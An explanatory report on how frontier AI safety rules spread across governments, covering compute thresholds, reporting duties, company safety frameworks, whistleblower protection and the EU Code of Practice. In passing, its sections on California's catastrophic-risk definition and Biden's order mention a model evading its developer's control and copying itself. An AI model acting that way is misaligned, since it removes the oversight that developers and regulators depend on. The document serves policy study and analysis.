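# How Frontier AI Safety Rules Spread Between Governments

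## What are the ideas, and what kinds of rule carry them?

Frontier AI safety rules are the laws, government orders and company pledges that address severe risks from the most capable AI models. Most date from after October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the federal government about their largest training runs. Since then, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted their own rules, members of Congress have drafted bills, and developers have signed international pledges. Most of these texts repeat the same few ideas, sometimes word for word, although the texts range from binding statutes to pledges that a company can drop at any time.

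A frontier model is, loosely, a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of what developers can build. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's 2025 statute, Senate Bill 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible tasks) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not their speed, and the total includes later fine-tuning (extra training after the original run) and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results).

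In the findings that open the act, the California legislature explained why it singled out these models. It was concerned that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe through malicious use or malfunction, such as hacking, biological attacks or loss of control, and it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

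Few models cross the compute thresholds. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The true number is probably higher, since developers often don't disclose the training compute of new models.

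A model's size is a rough stand-in for its danger, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to relying on it when he vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in September 2024. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. The legislature partly agreed a year later, acknowledging in its findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Under President Donald Trump's order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability.

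### Three ideas

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large training runs or large computing clusters. A government can adopt either without the other. Biden's order had both (Federal Register, 2023). It covered models above 10^26 operations, models above 10^23 if developers had trained them mainly on biological sequence data, and clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. California kept the 10^26 figure to decide which developers its statute covers, but does not require them to report their compute.

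A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. Some bills call it a safety and security protocol. It typically covers how the company tests for dangerous abilities, which results would call for safeguards, how staff respond to an incident, and how the company protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Large developers wrote such plans before any law required them. All nine schemes CSIS compared include a framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework, often in redacted form. The schemes differ on third-party audits, in which an outside body checks the developer's safety work. Illinois requires one every year, while California asks developers only to explain how they use outside assessors.

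Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing employees who report dangers or violations. Employees are best placed to notice most of what could go wrong at an AI developer, because it happens out of public sight. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law.

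### Six vehicles

A policy idea's vehicle is the legal or voluntary form it takes. The same 10^26 threshold can appear in an executive order or a state statute, and the choice determines who can remove it and what happens to a company that ignores it.

A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress. A later president can cancel it the same way, Congress can override it by statute, and courts can strike it down if it exceeds the president's powers. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so to impose duties on private companies, a president has to rely on a power that Congress has already granted. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents authority over industry for national defence. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced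 Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His own order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks for voluntary cooperation. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A separate clause prevents the order from being read as authority for mandatory licensing, and nobody can sue the government to enforce the order.

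An agency rule comes from a government department using powers delegated by a legislature. A US federal agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. Withdrawing the rule usually requires repeating this procedure, which can take a year or more, so a new president cannot revoke it just by signing an order. Courts can strike the rule down, Congress can overturn it, and the agency can enforce it with the penalties the statute allows. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but did not finish it before he left office. At the state level, New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, has broad power to write and enforce rules under the state's frontier AI law, according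 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A state statute needs a majority in the legislature and the governor's signature, or a supermajority to override a veto. In New York, the governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that lawmakers will later change it through a second law, called a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how New York lawmakers used one to replace much of their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with California's text. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one.

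A legislature can repeal its own statute, and a court can strike it down. Congress can also override a state statute, which lawyers call preemption. A president cannot do this by order alone, although Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The state attorney general usually enforces the statute. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same limit for a first violation and raises it to $3 million for later ones.

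A statute may not apply until months after it is signed. Newsom signed California's on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The delay is longer in Illinois. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's act in July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its duties not applying until 2028.

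Federal statutes work in much the same way, but the stakes are higher because they can override the laws of all fifty states at once. Two were proposed in the summer of 2026. One is a bipartisan House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The other is the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists as H.R. 9925.

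A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes, alone or with others, and can withdraw at any time. Companies keep such promises mainly because of pressure from customers, staff, journalists and governments. The main example is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 leading AI companies have signed. On one public tracker of those promises, which CSIS cites, the best performer received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. A statute can make such a promise enforceable without changing its content. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework now faces a civil penalty, even though it chose most of the framework's contents.

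An EU regulation is the Union's strongest type of law. The European Commission proposes it, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must agree. It then applies directly in every member state. The same three institutions must act to change or repeal it, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul it. The AI Act is a regulation, and the AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces its rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, which brings the heaviest duties. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

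The AI Act sets broad duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, and keep the system secure. The EU's Code of Practice explains them in more detail. Independent experts drafted it at the AI Office's invitation, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is optional, and a provider that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign, or later withdraws, still has every duty in the Act and must show compliance another way. The code has no penalties of its own but, unlike the Seoul pledges, it is tied to a law. The AI Office can have the code revised without amending the Act.

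### How policies spread

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026) reviews 25 years of articles on the subject from one journal of US state politics and identifies four main mechanisms: learning, competition, imitation and coercion.

Other governments can influence a town council's decision on whether to ban smoking in restaurants through learning, competition, imitation or coercion. The council learns if it votes for a ban after seeing that restaurants in a neighbouring town kept their customers under one. Competition might instead make it hold back, for fear that smokers will drive to the next town for dinner. Competition can also speed a policy up, as when a state starts a lottery because its residents keep crossing the border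 to buy tickets. The council imitates if it copies a ban from a city it admires without asking whether the ban worked. If the state government threatens to withhold the town's health funding until smoking stops, that is coercion.

Officials learn selectively. One study that Matthews and Boehmke cite found that they look for peers whose administrative capacity resembles their own. Another study found that states abandon laws that have floundered elsewhere, especially in states with similar politics. Competition can also lead to what economists call free-riding, where a state benefits from its neighbour's policy and does nothing itself.

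Policies can diffuse between governments at the same level or between levels, for instance from the states to Congress. In both cases, by definition, one government must influence another. If two towns ban smoking in the same month because both councils read the same medical report, no policy has diffused between them. Das and Guha (2026) likewise warn in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* that governments' public lists of their own AI systems may be similar because the governments face similar administrative problems, so a claim of diffusion needs evidence of a link, such as a borrowed template.

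A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, making change possible. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why a proposal can go unadopted for years and then pass quickly.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an oil spill or an earthquake, that draws public and official attention to a problem. Advocates who already have a proposal can use that attention to push it, so a focusing event may open a policy window.

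### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Vehicle | Step | Idea | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive order | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Compute threshold, compute reporting | Federal Register |
| May 2024 | Voluntary commitment | AI companies sign the Seoul commitments | Safety frameworks | CSIS |
| June 2024 | EU regulation | EU enacts the AI Act | Compute threshold, whistleblower protection | CSIS |
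| September 2024 | Agency rule (proposed) | Commerce Department publishes a draft rule | Compute reporting | Commerce Department |
| September 2024 | State bill | Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | Compute threshold, safety frameworks, whistleblower protection | CSIS |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive order | Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Compute threshold, compute reporting | Congressional Research Service |
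| June 2025 | State bill | New York legislature passes the RAISE Act | Compute threshold, safety frameworks | CSIS |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Commission publishes the Code of Practice | Safety frameworks, whistleblower protection | European Commission |
| 29 September 2025 | State statute | Newsom signs California's SB 53 | Compute threshold, safety frameworks, whistleblower protection | AGORA |
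| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | Challenge to state AI laws | Federal Register |
| 19 December 2025 | State statute | Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act | Compute threshold, safety frameworks | MultiState |
| 1 January 2026 | State statute | California's SB 53 takes effect | Compute threshold, safety frameworks, whistleblower protection | Goodwin |
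| 27 March 2026 | State statute | Hochul signs the RAISE chapter amendment | Compute threshold, safety frameworks | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary pre-release access | Federal Register |
| 4 June 2026 | Federal bill (draft) | Two House members propose a bipartisan AI framework | Three-year preemption | Roll Call |
| 6 July 2026 | State statute | Pritzker signs the Illinois act | Compute threshold, safety frameworks, whistleblower protection | Greenberg Traurig |
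| By 27 July 2026 | Federal bill | FRONTIER Act is before the House as H.R. 9925 | Federal oversight of frontier AI | Restrepo |
| December 2026 | State statutes | New York and Illinois laws await their start on 1 January 2027 | Compute threshold, safety frameworks; whistleblower protection in Illinois only | Davis Wright Tremaine, Greenberg Traurig |

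## How did the compute threshold outlive the duty to report compute?

Biden's executive order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about computing clusters able to train them. California and New York have since put the same threshold into statute, but not this reporting duty. The federal duty ended with the order in January 2025, and no mandatory federal requirement has replaced it.

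### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information, including from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined such a model mainly by what it could do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts, and perform well (or be easily modified to perform well) at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

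These companies had to report the training runs they had under way or planned, and how they protected those runs from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they secured the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to report whatever they had already found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

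Separately, anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster, even an individual who never trained a model, had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order told the Commerce Secretary, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting and to keep updating them. Until then, it set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models, 10^23 for biological models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. Biological models are usually far smaller than language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, each running at its peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. Reporting applied only to clusters housed in one datacenter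 and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to administer the Act. That power extends to studies of whether American industry can supply the national defence. Because it covers only gathering information, section 4.2 did not let the government stop a training run or block a release.

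Another part of the section, which relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The interim test was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster that met the 10^20 figure.

### The rule that Commerce never finished

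On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models. The government therefore collected this information at least once. In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the survey permanent, in a draft rule that the Federal Register (2024) published for comment.

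Under the draft, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would send back detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company that had reported once would have to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to declare before it could stop reporting.

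The draft also specified how to count operations. Much of the arithmetic in training multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the bureau would count as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would calculate 6×10^25 operations for a run of 1.2×10^26 and conclude that it was exempt.

The bureau kept the order's 10^26 threshold but changed the definition of a cluster, raising the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines sit in one datacenter. It moved biological models to a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds at the time, and that all new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year answering. The bureau said all or virtually all models then in use fell below 10^26, so the rule was mainly a way to monitor future models.

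In the draft, the bureau justified the reporting duty on grounds of defence supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment were adopting AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could build the strongest models and whether those models were reliable and hard to sabotage. It justified including safety testing in the same way, since an unreliable model is a poor component for a weapon. This was a natural way to fit the rule to the Defense Production Act, but it tied the duty to a federal power that no state has. The Act also made companies' answers confidential, so the system was of little use to state legislators who wanted the public to see what developers were doing.

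Comments on the draft rule closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau did not issue a final rule in the 101 days before the change of president. Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to his letter to Congress that March, published as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). AGORA's database entry for the draft, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists it as proposed and never finalised. The draft never had legal force, and a final rule would have been harder to remove.

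Federal officials now need companies' consent to examine models before release. Trump's June 2026 order provides for 30 days of voluntary pre-release access, down from 90 in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, also has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Officials may learn more about a given model from hands-on testing than from a written report. But a company can decline, and the testing comes near the end of development, whereas Biden's order also covered training runs still being planned.

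### Where the number went

Any legislature can copy a compute threshold because it is one line in a list of definitions, while a reporting duty needs an office to receive the reports, staff to read them and a legal power to compel them. Biden's order was in force for less than fifteen months, but in that time the EU finished its AI Act and California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill.

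The EU negotiators were working on their chapter about general-purpose models when the order came out, and CSIS describes the order's threshold as a benchmark for them. They set their own threshold ten times lower and gave it a different legal effect. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which qualifies it for the label of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. It does this through its AI Office.

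A provider above the threshold can challenge the presumption by arguing from its model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines (summarised in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A lower threshold of 10^23 operations marks the models whose providers have only basic duties on documentation and copyright.

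The EU also kept a reporting duty, though a much narrower one than Biden's. It covers models and does not extend to everyone who owns a computing cluster. A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that developers plan training runs and allocate computing power in advance, so they know early whether a model will cross the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duty by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

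California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, adopted the 10^26 figure in 2024 but covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. It extended to models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. CSIS gives the compute threshold for fine-tuning as 10^25 operations, but the enrolled text of the bill sets it at three times 10^25. The bill would also have put "know your customer" duties on the operators of computing clusters, the closest any state came to the order's provisions on who was renting large machines, but Newsom vetoed it.

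A cost test narrows a law as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a rented chip sustains 4×10^14 operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, and costs $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so the bill would have covered the model. At $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost about $97 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

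New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, also combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at a small fraction of the cost. Michigan's pending House Bill 4668 uses only spending thresholds, with no count of operations. It applies to models that cost more than $5 million in compute, from developers that spent more than $100 million on compute for their models in the previous 12 months.

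California's second bill, SB 53, replaced the test of model cost with a test of company revenue. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easier to establish than the market price of a training run because companies already record it. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, although CSIS gives its start as January 2027. The final version of New York's law adopted the same revenue test and dropped the distillation clause. A pending Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, also uses the revenue test.

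South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also ties safety duties to cumulative training compute. The Act leaves the threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26. Developers above it must manage risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry.

The federal government has moved away from the compute threshold. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule issued in January 2025, used one to decide which model weights needed protection, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Trump's June 2026 order relies on classified tests of hacking ability instead of a compute threshold. Congress may still choose its own definition, and a federal law that preempts state laws could displace the states' thresholds.

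| Rule | Training compute | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data; clusters at 10^20 per second | None | Ended January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for systemic risk; 10^23 for basic duties | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26; 3×10^25 for fine-tuning | Over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning | Veto, September 2024 |
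| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 10^26, or distillation from a frontier model | Over $100 million; over $5 million for distillation | Replaced March 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force |
| RAISE Act, final version | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Pending in June 2026 |
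| Michigan H.B. 4668 | None | Over $5 million for the model and $100 million in a year | Pending in June 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | None | In force |

### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical companies each sell one general-purpose model in Europe, California and New York. Alder is an established firm with $10 billion in annual revenue, and it trained its model with 3×10^25 operations. Birch and Cedar each used 2×10^26 operations, but Birch is a well-funded start-up with $200 million in annual revenue, while Cedar has $5 billion. At the chip speed and price assumed above, Alder's training run cost about $42 million, and Birch's and Cedar's cost about $278 million each.

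| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | No model report | Must report | Must report |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed |
| California SB 1047 | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| California SB 53 | Outside | Lighter duties only | All duties |
| RAISE Act, final version | Outside | Below the revenue line | Covered |

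No American rule on the model itself applies to Alder, although it is the richest of the three. Under Biden's order, it would still have had to report its cluster if the cluster was fast enough. In Europe, it must notify the AI Office and take on the heaviest duties, unless it persuades the Commission that its model is less capable than expected for its compute.

Birch is an example of what changed when legislators replaced the cost test with a revenue test. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have treated it exactly like Cedar, because both companies had spent the same amount on the same scale of training. Under SB 53, Birch is a frontier developer but not a large one. According to Gluck, it must still publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15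 days, and it may not retaliate against protected whistleblowers. It does not have to write, publish or follow a safety framework. It would have to do so if it belonged to a corporate group with revenue above $500 million, or passed that figure by itself in one calendar year.

The revenue test favors young companies, as its drafters presumably intended. But it also means that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers can train a model as powerful as Cedar's under much lighter duties. The cost tests did not have this gap, though they had the price problem.

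### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

The main objection to all these thresholds is still the one Newsom made in his veto message, that smaller and specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold catches less and less of what lawmakers were worried about. Distillation is the strongest example, because a small training run can give a model abilities that someone else developed with a very large one. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, and some models perform much better with more time to work on a problem.

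New York tried to deal with this directly through a distillation clause in the RAISE Act, but the clause was weaker than it looks. CSIS connects it to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 at a reported cost of about $6 million, though the full cost of developing it was probably much higher. The clause would have made such a model a frontier model if its developers had distilled it from one. But the act's duties fell only on a "large developer", a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training them. An outsider that distilled a leading model cheaply would have escaped those duties. A company that reached the same result by another technique would also have escaped them. CSIS suggests that legislators removed the clause because they saw that it didn't cover other techniques.

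Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that the measure is crude. The expert group that Newsom commissioned after his veto called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised lawmakers to include ways to change the number and, if needed, replace the metric. A law has to say whom it covers, and compute has a practical advantage over the alternatives because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas capability can be tested only once a model exists. Under the June 2026 order, a company cannot be sure that its model is covered until the government has tested it.

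The harm from a poor proxy depends on how the law treats the models it misclassifies. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork, since the act mainly requires publication and incident reports. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and the EU and California handle that case differently. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 using a list of criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the list, which includes the number of parameters and the size of the training data as well as compute. In California, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers, but that provision was dropped. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt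 them. Newsom's objection therefore applies more strongly to the law he signed than to the European one.

The EU's threshold may soon cover too many models. The Act describes 10^25 as an initial figure that should change with the technology, and the Commission can amend it through a delegated act without reopening the law, according to Mishcon de Reya. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), written for the news service MLex, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update by April, although experts and EU governments had urged one and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

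CSIS cites an Epoch AI count of three models above 10^26 and around fifteen more above 10^25. By that count, raising the European threshold from 10^25 to the American 10^26 would exempt about five in six of the models it now covers. Epoch had already identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, so the lower total probably leaves out models with less certain compute estimates.

The three models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all from 2025. Anthropic's Mythos is not on the list, although its ability to find software vulnerabilities prompted the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Epoch has to estimate training compute from outside the companies, so a model's absence from the list is weak evidence that it falls below the threshold. California's officials have the same difficulty. They enforce a law that covers models trained with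 more than 10^26 operations, but no one has to tell them which models those are.

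## How did companies' own safety frameworks become legal requirements?

A compute threshold determines which developers a rule covers. Most of the rules adopted since 2024 require those developers to write a safety framework and follow it. The earliest frameworks were voluntary documents from 2023, and the laws that now require frameworks borrow much of their structure from those documents.

### The first policies

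The idea for company safety frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) credits METR with the proposal. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research institute GovAI, count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's.

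Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped to start a "race to the top" among developers and to see policies like its own become industry standards or inform AI laws.

The British government took up the idea within about six weeks. It asked developers to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, and described nine practices for them to consider (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). Many leading companies had already promised six of these in July 2023. The first on the list was a newer one called "responsible capability scaling", in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not in place.

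### How a framework works

A capability threshold describes a new ability that would make a model much more dangerous. In OpenAI's 2026 framework, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could.

Evaluations test whether a model is near a threshold. Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, because a careless test makes it look weaker than it is. Companies typically plan to test during training, before deployment and after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

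Each threshold comes with safeguards. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and activated the third level in May 2025 for its most capable models. At that level, it runs separate programs called classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. It also protects the model's weights more strictly against theft.

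The last part is a condition for stopping. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, company leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

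In principle this is close to mechanical, but the companies found the thresholds hard to apply. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Passing didn't prove that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, stronger models were available. Some of OpenAI's tests can likewise rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot confirm that it has. Both companies report that they have applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, which is cautious but leaves the decision to the judgement of their own staff.

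Anthropic's stopping condition also allowed exceptions. Its first policy permitted looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, went much further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

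### The Seoul promises

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common set of promises. The companies listed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the United States, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20.

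Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In it, the company would name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples. The thresholds should be defined so that one can assess whether a model has breached them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

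These are the operative parts of the 2023 policies, restated so that any developer could adopt them. The governments also expected companies to consult trusted outsiders, including their home governments, on their thresholds and to share with them details too sensitive to publish. They did not create a body to check compliance, and companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained the change.

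Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit, and the other nine companies published theirs afterwards. The deadline probably helped, though some of the nine also had to prepare for European law. The companies that missed the deadline faced few consequences.

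### The EU's Code of Practice

The Commission appointed the independent experts who turned the AI Act's broad duties into a detailed code. They say the drafting took nine months, in a statement reproduced on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake each chaired one of the three working groups behind the Safety and Security chapter.

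Companies had input throughout. With the third draft, in March 2025, the European Commission offered dedicated workshops to model providers and national governments, according to its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The chairs also planned workshops for civil society groups and for businesses that build on the models.

The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out on 10 July 2025. The framework it calls for has the same basic structure as the company policies. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It must also explain who in the company is responsible for what and how it will update the framework.

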